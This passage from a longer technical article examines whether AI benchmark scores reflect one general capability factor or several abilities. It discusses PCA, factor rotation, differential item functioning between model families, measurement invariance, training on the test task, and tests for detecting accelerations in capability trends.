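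The choice of models can reverse a correlation. Across all 4,576 models on the leaderboard, scores on the MATH benchmark and on MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, correlate at 0.50. Among a selected group of 188, they correlate at −0.64. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal to size, since larger models do better on both tests. Within the selected group, no single index could represent both abilities well. If two scores correlate at $\rho$, no weighted average with positive weights can correlate with both above $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$, which is 0.42 here.

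The choice of tests matters too. Nine of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests consist of questions from one benchmark, MMLU, and none involves images. They acknowledge that this may inflate the general factor, which usually explains 40–50% of the variance in human intelligence tests. Benchmarks also tend to have far more questions than human tests, so chance lowers their correlations less. Among the six tests with at most 52 questions, the average correlation was 0.63 instead of 0.73.

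Many of the scores behind Epoch AI's figure are also missing. Epoch AI replaces each one with a weighted average of the five most similar models' scores. These replacements can raise the first component's share by following the shared pattern too closely, if the models are alike in most respects, or lower it by adding noise, if the models are poor matches. The 15 benchmarks in Epoch AI's correlation analysis overlap much better. If every pair of them correlated at 0.73, the first component would explain 75% of the variance, well above the half it explains in the larger table.

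Models can also differ greatly when the first component is large. The first component of the six leaderboard scores explains 76% of the variance, but when Sha and Zhao weighted the six benchmarks at random, the top model changed 38% of the time. The model with the highest unweighted average ranked 441st on MATH.

### Evidence for more than one ability

Parallel analysis of Ilić and Gignac's data indicated one factor, but a one-factor model fitted poorly, scoring 0.81 on an index where 0.95 is the usual minimum. This may be partly because parallel analysis is weak at detecting smaller abilities when one component dominates. The component variances of 12 standardised tests add up to 12. In this data the largest is at least 9, which leaves at most 3 for all the others. The second component in random data of the same size has a variance of about 1.2, so a second ability would need at least about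 40% of the remaining variance to be detected.

Ilić and Gignac had expected four separate abilities under the general one, based on theories of human intelligence, but that model produced negative variances, which are impossible. Their final model has a general factor and a factor for knowledge and reading, and it lets three pairs of similar tests correlate beyond what those factors explain. It fits well, with a fit score of 0.98, partly because they adjusted it to the same data used to measure the fit.

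Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, reached a different conclusion from data on 29 models and 27 tasks. They found three factors, using a rule that balances fit against simplicity to choose the number: comprehension (33% of the variance), predicting text (31%) and reasoning (17%). The fit was poor, which they attribute to the small number of models, but a Bayesian analysis grouped the tasks in much the same way.

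These figures seem to contradict a dominant general factor, but the tasks had an average correlation of 0.56, so the first principal component of the same table would explain at least 57% of the variance. The difference comes from rotation. When there are several factors, the data determine only their combined contribution:

$$\Lambda f = (\Lambda Q)(Q'f)$$

Let $\Lambda$ be the matrix of loadings, $f$ the vector of factors, and $Q$ any rotation. The rotated factors $Q'f$ with loadings $\Lambda Q$ fit exactly as well as the original ones. Analysts usually choose a rotation that gives each test a high loading on one factor and low loadings on the rest, because this makes the factors easier to name.

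Suppose three mathematics tests and three language tests correlate at 0.8 within each group and at 0.5 between the groups.

| Description | First factor | Second factor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrotated | General ability, 68% | Mathematics versus language, 18% | 87% |
| Rotated | Mathematics, 43% | Language, 43% | 87% |

In the rotated version, mathematics tests load at 0.89 on the mathematics factor and 0.28 on the language factor. One analyst could report a strong general ability and another could report two separate abilities, and both would be describing the same six tests correctly. Correlations alone cannot show which description is better.

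Burnell and colleagues have some evidence from outside the scores that reasoning and text prediction are separate abilities. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, correlated at 0.44 with the reasoning factor but at −0.50 with the text prediction factor. If a training method improves one ability and harms another, that is a good reason to measure them separately. But instruction-tuned models also differ from other models in age and developer, and with 29 models both correlations are imprecise.

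In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) analysed the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks and found eight factors, including long-document comprehension, social and ethical judgement, and graduate-level reasoning. They combined a target of 85% of the variance explained with Kaiser's rule, which keeps every component with a variance above 1, the variance of a single standardised column. Kaiser's rule is lenient for a table of this shape, since random data with 60 rows and 44 columns would produce about 18 components that pass it. Maimon and colleagues do not claim that eight is the one correct number, and say that it also reflects how easily they could interpret the factors.

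Epoch AI's parallel analysis supports one large component and a borderline second one. The second has positive weights for benchmarks in which a model acts over many steps, such as doing office work or operating a computer, and negative weights for video comprehension, visual physics and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five models with the highest values are all Anthropic's Claude models and the five with the lowest are all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness". Because it is uncorrelated with the first component, a high value means a model is better at these agent tasks than its general capability would suggest. This fits how Claude models' scores differed from predictions in the Rosetta Stone paper.

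### Four abilities from a table that is 94% empty

Including people in the comparison makes a single scale harder to defend. Most people solve the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI easily and do little better than guess on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. No single ranking fits both. In September 2026 a four-ability version of the index added nine levels of human skill as test-takers and gave each test-taker $m$ four abilities $\theta_{m1}$ to $\theta_{m4}$. The expected score on benchmark $b$ is

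$$g_b + (1-g_b)\,\sigma\!\left(\sum_{k=1}^{4} a_{bk}\theta_{mk} - d_b\right)$$

where $g_b$ is the score from guessing, $d_b$ the difficulty, and $a_{bk}$ how strongly the benchmark draws on ability $k$. The abilities add up, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Judging by the benchmarks that define them, the four are abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long tasks done as an agent, and older question-answering tests.

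This model predicted scores left out of the fit much better than a one-ability version did. But the scores fill only 6% of the table, and the model has to estimate four abilities from the average test-taker's six or so scores. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the estimation produced different sets of abilities.

Two assumptions about order helped narrow the possible solutions. The first requires a domain expert to be at least as good as a skilled generalist on every ability, and a committee to be at least as good as one of its members. The second favours solutions in which each new release in a family of AI models improves on the last, though strong data can override it. The first assumption alone still left two competing solutions. With both, all ten runs agreed on what the four abilities were, but four of the ten placed the human levels and 18 older or smaller models differently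 on the agent ability while fitting the scores equally well.

The better predictions are evidence that a single number leaves out something systematic, at least when people are among the test-takers. They are weaker evidence for these four abilities in particular. For instance, the older question-answering benchmarks were mostly last run on models from mid-2024 or before, so the "ability" they measure partly reflects when evaluators used the tests. The statistical model also assumes that newer releases tend to be better, which builds in some of the tendency of the abilities to rise together.

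### Separating capability from model size

A large common factor might just reflect the size of the models. Kearns tested this on 4,395 openly available models and 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles that range from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. Kearns measured size by the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training.

Kearns first predicted each subtask's scores from model size and kept the part that size didn't predict. The average rank correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the variance of the first component fell from 11.70 to 9.34 out of 19, or from 62% to 49% of the total. Size clearly contributes to the common component, but most of that component remains after removing the effect of size.

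Kearns then built a "structured capabilities model", which includes size in the estimation itself. Each capability $k$ of model $m$ is

$$c_{mk} = w_k \ln n_m + \varepsilon_{mk}$$

where $n_m$ is the number of parameters, $w_k$ the effect of size on that capability, and $\varepsilon_{mk}$ whatever else makes the model better or worse at it. The capabilities in turn determine the subtask scores, and each subtask has its own error term. A larger model should therefore be more capable, but two models of the same size can differ. The scores enter as log-odds, corrected for guessing.

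Parallel analysis had indicated five factors, and Kearns compared versions with five factors that included or left out each of the two changes.

| Version | Shares of the common variance, largest factors |
|---|---|
| Raw scores, without size | 72%, 16% |
| Log-odds, without size | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Log-odds, with size | 41%, 36%, 14% |

The dominant factor in the first row already splits up in the middle row, where the scores are converted to log-odds, and adding size then changes almost nothing. This counts against Kearns's conclusion that the factor was a proxy for size and that including size shows it to be illusory. The split does not rule out a general ability either, because the shares also depend on the rotation.

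Including size improves the model's fit on criteria that weigh likelihood against the number of parameters, but slightly worsens its fit on measures of how closely it reproduces the correlations.

The three main capabilities in the structured model start to rise at different AI model sizes. As AI models get larger, scores improve first on tasks such as counting objects, then on tasks that involve sarcasm or common-sense reasoning about causes, and finally on tasks that require keeping track of many steps. Kearns interprets these as distinct capabilities, but scores on easy, medium and hard tests of a single ability would also improve in that order.

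A second experiment tested whether the estimated capabilities help predict scores on a subtask that wasn't used to estimate them. Kearns left out one subtask at a time, estimated capabilities from the other 18, and used the lower-scoring 80% of models to learn how scores on the missing subtask depend on those capabilities. Kearns then predicted the scores of the top 20% and compared this method with two others, one using principal components, as Ruan and colleagues do for forecasting, and one using only model size.

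| Basis of the prediction | Average squared error, in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.16 |
| Principal components | 1.47 |
| Model size alone | 3.56 |

Both sets of capability estimates clearly predicted scores better than model size alone, which is further evidence that the scores have more in common than the effect of size. The structured model had a smaller error than principal components on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference is not statistically significant. About 70% of the difference in average error comes from one subtask, which tests reasoning about the timing of events. Without that subtask, the average error is 0.89 for the structured model and 0.99 for principal components.

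Two models with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in the amount and quality of their training data and in how much further training they received. Any of these differences could produce the common component that remains after accounting for size.

### One ability, or many that improve together

Epoch AI describes two possible reasons for a large first component. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who raises that ability improves everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many distinct abilities that must be improved separately. Developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things.

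The history of AI has examples of both. AlphaGo played Go better than any human and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, but outperformed specialised systems on many language tasks.

A table of scores can hardly tell the two worlds apart. In the deep world, scores follow the one-factor equation, $x_{mb} = \lambda_b f_m + e_{mb}$, where $f_m$ is the underlying ability of model $m$ and $b$ stands for the benchmark. In the contingent world, let $r_m$ stand for the resources behind the model, such as money, computing power and training data, and let $\beta_b$ be how much the skill tested by benchmark $b$ gains from them:

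$$x_{mb} = \beta_b r_m + u_{mb}$$

The two equations have the same form, so they can produce the same correlations. Suppose a developer doubles its budget and buys twice as much training material for mathematics, law and programming. Scores in all three fields rise together, even if training on mathematics does not improve a model's knowledge of law. PCA would find a strong common component, and adding more benchmarks in the same fields would make that component look more certain.

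Training a model on one skill should raise its scores in other fields if the scores reflect a shared ability, but not if they reflect separate ones. The most direct test would be to take two copies of the same model, train one further on mathematics, and compare their scores in fields the extra training did not cover. The result could also be mixed, with larger gains in fields closer to mathematics.

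Comparing existing developers is a weaker version of this experiment. Anthropic has concentrated on agentic coding, and its models in Epoch AI's data are not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence for the contingent world. It considers the heavy spending on industry-specific training data somewhat stronger evidence, because developers would have less reason to pay for such data if every ability improved without it. However, training on those data might still generalise well.

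Another approach is to find an unusual test that nobody has trained a model for, and see whether scores on it follow the common factor. One possible example comes from Haznitrama and colleagues, who gave ten models an image version of Raven's matrices, a reasoning test that involves completing a pattern of shapes. Accuracy correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on 11 standard benchmarks. But with ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be between about −0.6 and 0.7, and three of the models did no better than guessing. The models also did better on the text versions of the tests, so the low correlation may reflect trouble with images rather than a separate kind of reasoning. Average performance across all the tests that Haznitrama and colleagues introduced correlated at 0.86 with the standard benchmarks.

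Outsiders seldom know what a model saw in training, so they have difficulty telling whether a test is unusual for it. Epoch AI also suspects that benchmarks on which the best models do badly get more attention, so the known exceptions may make abilities look more separate than they are.

Ilić and Gignac raise a similar question about whether their general factor represents intelligence or achievement. A high score may reflect an ability to solve new problems or training on many similar ones. They leave the question open because their tests were not designed to be new to the models.

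Whether there is one underlying ability or many separate ones, scores will rise broadly as long as developers have the resources to improve everything at once, and the shared factor will predict most benchmarks well. The difference matters for abilities that developers do not train. A model's position on the factor is informative about those abilities if there is one underlying ability, but it may reveal very little about them if there are many, however much of the variance in existing tests the factor explains.

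## Whether the shared factor holds when tests or models change

If a model's abilities are separate and merely improve together, the factor that summarises them can come to measure something different when tests or models change. Evaluators replace saturated benchmarks with new ones, which may draw on other abilities. Developers release new kinds of model, such as reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Developers also train for the sorts of test they expect, which can raise scores on those tests more than it raises anything else. These changes often happen at the same time, so a shift in the factor seldom has one obvious cause.

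### Conditions for comparing groups of models

Measurement invariance is the condition that a test relates to the underlying ability in the same way in every group. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, use a definition that the psychometrician William Meredith gave in 1993:

$$F(x \mid f, g) = F(x \mid f)$$

Here $F$ is the distribution of the scores $x$, $f$ is the underlying ability and $g$ is the group. Models with the same ability should have the same distribution of scores, regardless of developer or release date.

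This condition is strict, so psychometricians also work with weaker versions. In a linear model, these concern the parameters of

$$x_{mb} = \nu_{bg} + \lambda_{bg} f_m + e_{mb}$$

where $\nu_{bg}$ is the average score on benchmark $b$ of models in group $g$ with an ability of zero, and $\lambda_{bg}$ is the loading in that group.

| Level | What must be the same in every group | What analysts can then compare |
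|---|---|---|
| Same structure | Which benchmarks depend on which factors | Only the general pattern |
| Same loadings | Also $\lambda$, or the slope in item response theory (IRT) | Gains and gaps within each group |
| Same difficulties | Also $\nu$, or the difficulty in IRT | Models from different groups |

Suppose older models score $40 + 10f$ on a benchmark and newer models score $50 + 10f$. The loadings are equal, so a gain of 10 points means one unit of ability in either group. But a newer model scores 10 points more than an equally able older one, so an analyst who assumes equal difficulties will overrate it by one unit. If newer models instead score $40 + 5f$, even gains are not comparable, since 5 points mean half a unit among older models and a whole unit among newer ones. The Canadian price data had this problem of unequal loadings when the loadings changed during the pandemic,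 with periods as the groups.

Sühr and colleagues mainly criticise the use of human personality and intelligence tests on language models, but they argue that invariance between language models can't be taken for granted either. MMLU, a broad knowledge test, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. If these two subjects are scored together, a 10-point improvement in law raises the combined score by 8.5 points, while the same improvement in chemistry raises it by 1.5. A developer could raise a model's score considerably by training it on legal texts, but it would be odd to conclude that the model had become more intelligent in general. Sühr and colleagues still consider such benchmarks useful for ranking models, but they object to treating the scores as measurements of a trait.

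### How a benchmark can favour one family

Differential item functioning (DIF) means that test-takers of equal ability but from different groups have different chances on the same item. In the equation behind the ECI, it appears as one extra term:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_b(C_m - D_b) + \delta_{bg}$$

Here $p$ is the expected score, $C_m$ is the model's capability, and $\alpha_b$ and $D_b$ are the benchmark's slope and difficulty. The new term $\delta_{bg}$ is the advantage or disadvantage of group $g$ on benchmark $b$. It has the same effect as lowering the difficulty by $\delta_{bg}/\alpha_b$ for that group alone. An advantage of 0.5 equals 2.4 ECI points on a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, such as ARC-AGI, and 6.3 points on one with a slope of 0.08, such as WeirdML.

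For example, a model with a true capability of 150 might take ten benchmarks, each with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. Other families' scores have already fixed these parameters. If the model's own family has an advantage of 0.5 on four of the benchmarks, an analyst who leaves out $\delta$ will estimate the model's capability at about 152.

| | Four benchmarks that favour the family | Six other benchmarks |
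|---|---|---|
| Actual score | 62% | 50% |
| Score predicted for a capability of 152 | 55% | 55% |
| Residual, percentage points | +7 | −5 |

Two points is a tenth of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on the index. Here the problem at least shows up in the residuals. But if all ten benchmarks favoured the family equally, the estimate would be 155 and every residual would be zero.

Even visible residuals don't identify the true capability. A model with a capability of 155 and a *disadvantage* of 0.5 on the six other benchmarks would get the same ten scores. DIF is always relative to other items, so an analyst has to assume either that certain benchmarks favor no family or that the advantages and disadvantages average out to zero, and cannot confirm either assumption from the scores.

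A positive $\delta$ can reflect real skill rather than an unfair benchmark. For example, Claude models' unexpectedly high scores on SWE-bench Verified could come from real skill at fixing software. In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) treat a model family's advantage as part of its ability. In their model, a family's skills depend on model size, the amount of training data and a family-specific term for how well it turns these into skill. That term affects every benchmark that draws on the skill, whereas a DIF term affects one item. Choosing between the two terms means deciding whether an advantage counts as capability.

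### Families of models in close rankings

*Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) measures DIF between five families of openly available models (Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi). It uses answers to individual questions from five benchmarks, with 1,823 to 5,000 models per benchmark.

1. They summarised each model's answers with between 8 and 128 ability dimensions, without using the family labels. A broad strength in, say, algebra should therefore count as ability instead of DIF.
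2. For each question, they estimated every family's remaining advantage and took the gap between the most and least favoured families.
3. They kept the half of the questions with the smallest gaps, while preserving the benchmark's mix of subjects and difficulty.
4. They ranked the models on these questions and compared the result with the full ranking. As a control, they did the same with 1,000 random selections of equal length and similar composition.

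They selected the questions using models from half of the publishers, ranked the other half's models on those questions, and then swapped the halves. They did this to avoid choosing questions to suit the models they were ranking.

The overall rankings hardly changed, with only 2.5–4.2% of all pairs of models from different families switching places. But many of the pairs that had been within one percentage point of each other did switch.

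| Benchmark | Close pairs reversed, low-DIF questions | Close pairs reversed, random questions |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

At a reversal rate of 50%, the original order would not predict the new one at all, so we can infer very little from a lead of less than a point on MMLU-Pro. On WinoGrande, selecting items at random reverses close rankings as often as selecting them by DIF, so DIF has no additional effect there.

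Differences between families explain only part of the effect, because close pairs within one family also reversed more often than under random selection, by about 10 percentage points on the four affected benchmarks. The excess for pairs from different families was 7 to 18 points higher than that. The size of the effect also depends on how the analyst adjusts for ability. A more direct estimation method gave excesses of 7.5 to 23.1 points instead of 16.9 to 28.6.

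The estimated advantages were partly reproducible. The family effects on individual questions had correlations of 0.31 to 0.59 across the two halves of publishers. Two language models labelled the content of the affected questions, but no topic or format reliably explained the advantages. No family gained from the change of questions on every benchmark, so much of this DIF should cancel out in an index built from many benchmarks. Zheng and Yang also stress that the low-DIF questions are not a truer measure of ability. Those questions may leave out things that one family really does better.

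*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that a general factor is more stable across groups than raw scores. It analysed over 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. The relationship between model size and raw scores varied a lot with the contributor, the architecture and the type of further training, and its reliability was only 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. The relationship between size and the general factor had a reliability of 0.97. This result concerns only one relationship and doesn't establish that the loadings or difficulties are equal in every group.

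### Training for the test task

Practice is one plausible source of DIF. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish two ways training can raise a benchmark score. In data contamination, the model sees the test questions themselves. In "training on the test task", developers use what they know about a test to choose training data, for example by including many multiple-choice questions. They don't regard the latter as malpractice. A student who works through old exam papers isn't cheating, but comparing their score with that of a student who has never seen the exam format mixes up knowledge with preparation.

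Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues find that old and new models follow the same relationship between pretraining compute and MMLU accuracy once all of them get the same further training on the task before the test. Without this adjustment, newer models score higher than older ones for the same compute. The adjustment also makes progress look less abrupt. Accuracy starts to rise at a much smaller scale, instead of high accuracy seeming to emerge only in large models.

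In the equation, newer models have a positive $\delta$ on MMLU. If developers prepare for only a few benchmarks, part of the effect enters the index's capability estimate and the rest appears in the residuals. If they prepare about equally for every benchmark in the index, the whole effect enters the capability estimate, as in the example where all ten benchmarks favoured one family. Models would then score lower on an unfamiliar test than the index predicts.

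Two tests of the same ability can also appear to measure different abilities if some models are better prepared for one of them. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compares model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of math word problems. The rankings differ considerably under ordinary testing, but agree much more after each model undergoes a round of reinforcement learning on the task, starting from a single example. The models trained on the same questions used to test them, so the adjusted scores themselves are hard to interpret. Still, the closer agreement suggests that some of the original disagreement came from differences in familiarity with the task.

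Scores after equal preparation measure how well models can do with practice, whereas unadjusted scores measure how well they do as released. Users have reason to discount a model's practice when they use its score to predict performance on a different task, but not when they want a model for multiple-choice exams.

### A smaller first component in newer models

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, asks whether the general factor has weakened as models have changed. The data cover 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 and 14 benchmarks, but fewer than half of the model-benchmark pairs have a score. Only 22 models have results on all four of MMLU, GSM8K, the mathematics benchmark MATH and the programming benchmark HumanEval. Krakauer applied PCA to these four benchmarks within each of four periods. The last column gives an approximate average for random, unrelated scores.

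| Period | Models | First component's share | Share in unrelated scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% | About 70% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | Just under 50% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | Just under 50% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% | About 60% |

Krakauer's explanation is that developers all improved their models the same way until early 2024, by making them larger and training them on more data, and then began to specialise. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1 appeared in the last period.

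The drop to 64% is the least informative figure because it comes from only four models, so few that four unrelated benchmarks would give nearly the same share. Krakauer calls the apparent second factor in this period suggestive and notes that parallel analysis, which compares results with those from random tables, cannot be applied to it. In all seven analyses where it could be applied, the first component passed and the second did not.

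The two middle periods, with seven models each, are a better comparison. With GPQA Diamond as a fifth benchmark, the share falls from 92% to 77%, which corresponds to a fall in the average correlation from about 0.90 to 0.71. But with only seven models, an observed correlation of 0.71 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.95. Averaging over ten pairs of benchmarks narrows this range somewhat, though all ten pairs rely on the same seven models.

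Even a real fall in the share need not mean that the factor changed. Suppose each of five benchmark scores equals capability plus specific variation with a variance of 0.1. If capability has a standard deviation of 1 among the models of one period, any two benchmarks correlate at $1/1.1 = 0.91$, and the first component's share is 93%. If the standard deviation is 0.5 among the models of the next period, the correlation is $0.25/0.35 = 0.71$ and the share is 77%. Every loading equals 1 in both periods, so the whole fall comes from the narrower range of capability. It happens to be as large as the fall Krakauer found.

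Models in the later period may well have been more alike. Average scores rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, which left less room for high scores to differ. Specialisation would also lower the shared factor's share of the variance, and that share alone can't distinguish the two explanations. Testing invariance requires comparing the loadings and difficulties themselves, which takes many more models.

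### How much of the factor is a shared time trend

In Krakauer's data, a linear trend in release date explains 47% (GSM8K) to 72% (GPQA Diamond) of the variance in individual benchmark scores. This shared trend can inflate the first component, so Krakauer removed each benchmark's trend and applied PCA to how much better or worse each model scored than its release date would predict. For the 19 models with results on all five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive, averaging 0.71.

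Most of the common component therefore doesn't come from steady progress over time. It can still reflect resources, because models released in the same month can differ in size and cost.

Krakauer also ran the PCA on the earliest models, then repeated it after adding each later model in order of release. On the four-benchmark battery, the first component's share of the variance stayed above 90% throughout. It peaked at 95.5% in early 2024 and ended at 93.3%, while the second component's share grew from 3.1% to 3.9%. Krakauer argues that this expanding window hides the recent decline because the early models keep the range of ability wide. That is true, but a single index for models from several years covers the same wide range, and over that range one number still summarised these four benchmarks almost completely.

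Krakauer further claims that abilities trade off against each other beneath the general factor. After subtracting the first component from the five benchmarks, 7 of the 10 correlations between the residuals are negative, with an average of −0.24. But PCA produces this result by construction. When five benchmarks have nearly equal weights, each model's five residuals add up to about zero, so the variance of their sum is zero as well. If each residual has variance $s^2$ and any two correlate at $r$,

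$$5s^2 + 20rs^2 = 0, \qquad r = -\tfrac{1}{4}$$

An average of −0.24 is therefore not evidence of a trade-off. The residual correlations between particular tests are more informative: MATH and GPQA Diamond remain positively correlated, as do GSM8K and HumanEval, which suggests that harder reasoning and more routine problem-solving are partly distinct. But the residual correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond dropped from 0.92 in the first of the two middle periods to 0.13 in the second, so even these groups are uncertain with this little data.

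### How a new benchmark rotates the factor

Geometrically, the weights of the first principal component form a direction. If $v$ and $v'$ are the weights before and after some change, both scaled to length one, the angle $\theta$ between them satisfies

$$\cos\theta = \sum_b v_b v'_b$$

An angle of 0° means that the factor weights the benchmarks exactly as before. In the expanding window with four benchmarks, no new model rotated the factor by more than 0.57°. When Krakauer added GPQA Diamond, the largest rotation was 6.4°. The four older benchmarks alone would not have shown this, because they barely measured the dimension along which the models differed.

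This rotation of 6.4° is too small to support a conclusion as strong as Krakauer's, that being generally intelligent means something different since the arrival of reasoning models and tool use. Krakauer calls it "the Great Rotation", but if all five weights start at 0.45, it changes a typical weight by only 0.05. Because the first component holds 90% of the variance, the old and new factor values would correlate above 0.999, and the ranking of the models would hardly change.

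A single model, DeepSeek V3, also causes most of the movement. The 6.4° rotation occurs when it enters the data, and leaving it out of the complete set rotates the factor by 5.6°, the most of any model and well above the 19-model average of 1.9°. DeepSeek V3 isn't one of the reasoning models Krakauer names. Leaving out GPT-4, which dates from the period when the factor was supposedly most uniform, causes the second-largest rotation, 3.4°.

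Adding MMLU-Pro as a sixth benchmark has a larger effect. The first component's share falls to 62%, and HumanEval's weight falls from 0.45 to 0.20. The correlation between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro is 0.04. But only nine models have scores on all six benchmarks, so the sample of models changed along with the set of benchmarks. The second component is again no larger than its counterpart in random data. Krakauer's results make it plausible that harder tests reveal differences that older tests miss, but they don't establish how large those differences are.

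### Why random removal is a weak test

Researchers often check stability by removing part of the data at random. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) split each of five benchmarks into two random halves, ranked the models on each half and compared the two rankings, repeating this ten times per benchmark. The rank correlation between halves was 0.977 to 0.996 when models were ranked by IRT ability, and 0.943 to 0.994 when they were ranked by raw accuracy. The largest gain was on WinoGrande, from 0.943 to 0.981. IRT helps because it gives more weight to questions that separate strong models from weak ones.

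This shows that the rankings depend little on which questions from the same pool a model happened to get, but not that the pool measures the right thing. The two halves share a format, and models that practised this format will do well on both. Hardy and colleagues also found pairs of questions that remained correlated under every factor structure they tried. A random split often puts these pairs in different halves, which makes the halves agree more closely than independent tests would.

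Rankings on separate but related benchmarks are a harder test. Li and colleagues found a rank correlation between GSM8K and MMLU's elementary mathematics questions of 0.74 for IRT ability and 0.50 for raw accuracy. IRT improves the agreement, but the agreement is still much lower than between two halves of one benchmark, even though both tests cover simple mathematics.

Maimon and colleagues tested how much their eight factors changed when they removed models or tasks. Removing 30% of the models at random moved the factors by less than 14°, and removing any one task moved them by at most 2.4°. By the convention they use, angles of up to 25° indicate strong similarity. PCA components also barely changed when tasks or models were removed, but the researchers did not accept this as evidence that PCA had found the real abilities. For the same reason, the stability of their own factors does not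 show that those factors are the real abilities.

Randomly removing benchmarks leaves a smaller sample of the same kinds of test, so it cannot show what happens when a new kind of test changes the mixture. Suppose 36 of 40 benchmarks measure ability A and four measure ability B, and the two abilities are unrelated across models. Removing 12 benchmarks at random always leaves at least 24 tests of A and at most four of B, so the first component measures A every time. If evaluators then add 40 new tests of B to the original set, tests of B outnumber tests of A by 44 to 36, and the first component rotates by about 90° to measure B. Real abilities correlate, which makes the shift smaller, but the stability check would still not have predicted it. If the original set had contained no tests of B, removing benchmarks could not have revealed that anything was missing.

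Likewise, a random tenth of the models resembles the other nine tenths, but next year's models may not. Both Maimon and colleagues and Li and colleagues also held out models systematically. Li and colleagues used ARC, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI, and estimated each model's ability from a short test that picks the most informative questions. The two studies report errors on different scales, so only figures within a row are comparable.

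| What the researchers measured | Held-out models similar to the rest | Held-out models that differ from the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting task scores (Maimon and colleagues) | 0.095 | 0.32–0.42 for the newest models |
| Error in ability on ARC (Li and colleagues) | 0.084 | 0.126 for models released from May 2024 |
| Error in ability on ARC (Li and colleagues) | 0.084 | 0.091 for the Mixtral family |

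Mixtral models activate only part of their network for each piece of text, but this difference in design hardly affected how well the eight factors predicted their scores. Release date had a larger effect, and the error for the newest models was three to four times the usual level. Maimon and colleagues attribute much of that error to a few models, however, and conclude that the same set of abilities still mostly describes newer models.

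The increase on ARC was smaller, at about 50%, and it was 31% and 38% when Li and colleagues let the test stop earlier. This was a fairly mild check, however. They compared the short test with an ability estimate from all the questions, which rests on the same IRT model, so an advantage that newer models had on every question would have cancelled out. The newer models also came from the same leaderboard as the older ones, and Hardy and colleagues point out that many of its entries are variants of a small number of base models. Thousands of such entries provide much less independent information than thousands of unrelated models would, and good results on them are weak evidence about a model trained in a new way.

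## Reading changes of pace from the capability trend

Whether progress seems to be speeding up depends largely on the capability estimates of the newest models, which are the least certain. The question matters for safety because AI companies increasingly use their own models for research. If the models speed up that research, better models arrive sooner and speed it up further, which leaves less time to test each generation and prepare safeguards. A bend in the capability trend could be an early sign of this feedback loop, but it could also come from a new training method, more computing power or a change in the tests.

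### Two lines and a ratio

The usual test fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint $\tau$:

$$C(t) = a + b_1 t + (b_2 - b_1)\max(0,\ t-\tau)$$

Here $C(t)$ is the capability of the best model at time $t$, $b_1$ is the pace before the breakpoint, and $b_2$ is the pace after it. The slope ratio is $b_2/b_1$, so a ratio of 2 means the pace doubled. Analysts normally include only frontier models, those that beat every earlier model when they came out.

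Ho and colleagues applied this test to the capabilities they had estimated with an S-shaped score curve. The best breakpoint was in spring 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before it and by 0.689 afterwards, a ratio of 1.95. That is roughly 8 and 16 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ratio stays the same because changing the unit multiplies both slopes by the same number.

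### Fast detection and frequent false alarms

Ho and colleagues simulated an acceleration to measure how quickly the test would detect a real one. They generated scores for simulated models whose capability suddenly began to grow faster, on simulated benchmarks whose difficulty rose steadily, and ran the whole estimation on those scores. The test estimated the breakpoint from the scores alone and raised an alarm when the slope ratio passed a set threshold.

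With moderate noise, the test detected a doubling of pace within two to three months if all models sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made little difference to detection time.

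Ho and colleagues also simulated data without any acceleration. The test still raised an alarm in 38% of cases on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Suppose the pace has doubled in 10 out of 100 cases, and the test catches all 10. At the average rate, it will also give about 34 false alarms in the other 90, so fewer than one alarm in four is real. Even at the lowest rate, more than half the alarms would be false. This makes the quick detections less impressive, since a test with frequent false alarms will sometimes raise an alarm soon after a real change by chance. Ho and colleagues recommend the test only for flagging possible accelerations that other evidence can then confirm or rule out.

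False alarms are common partly because the second line has so little data behind it. The standard error of a slope is

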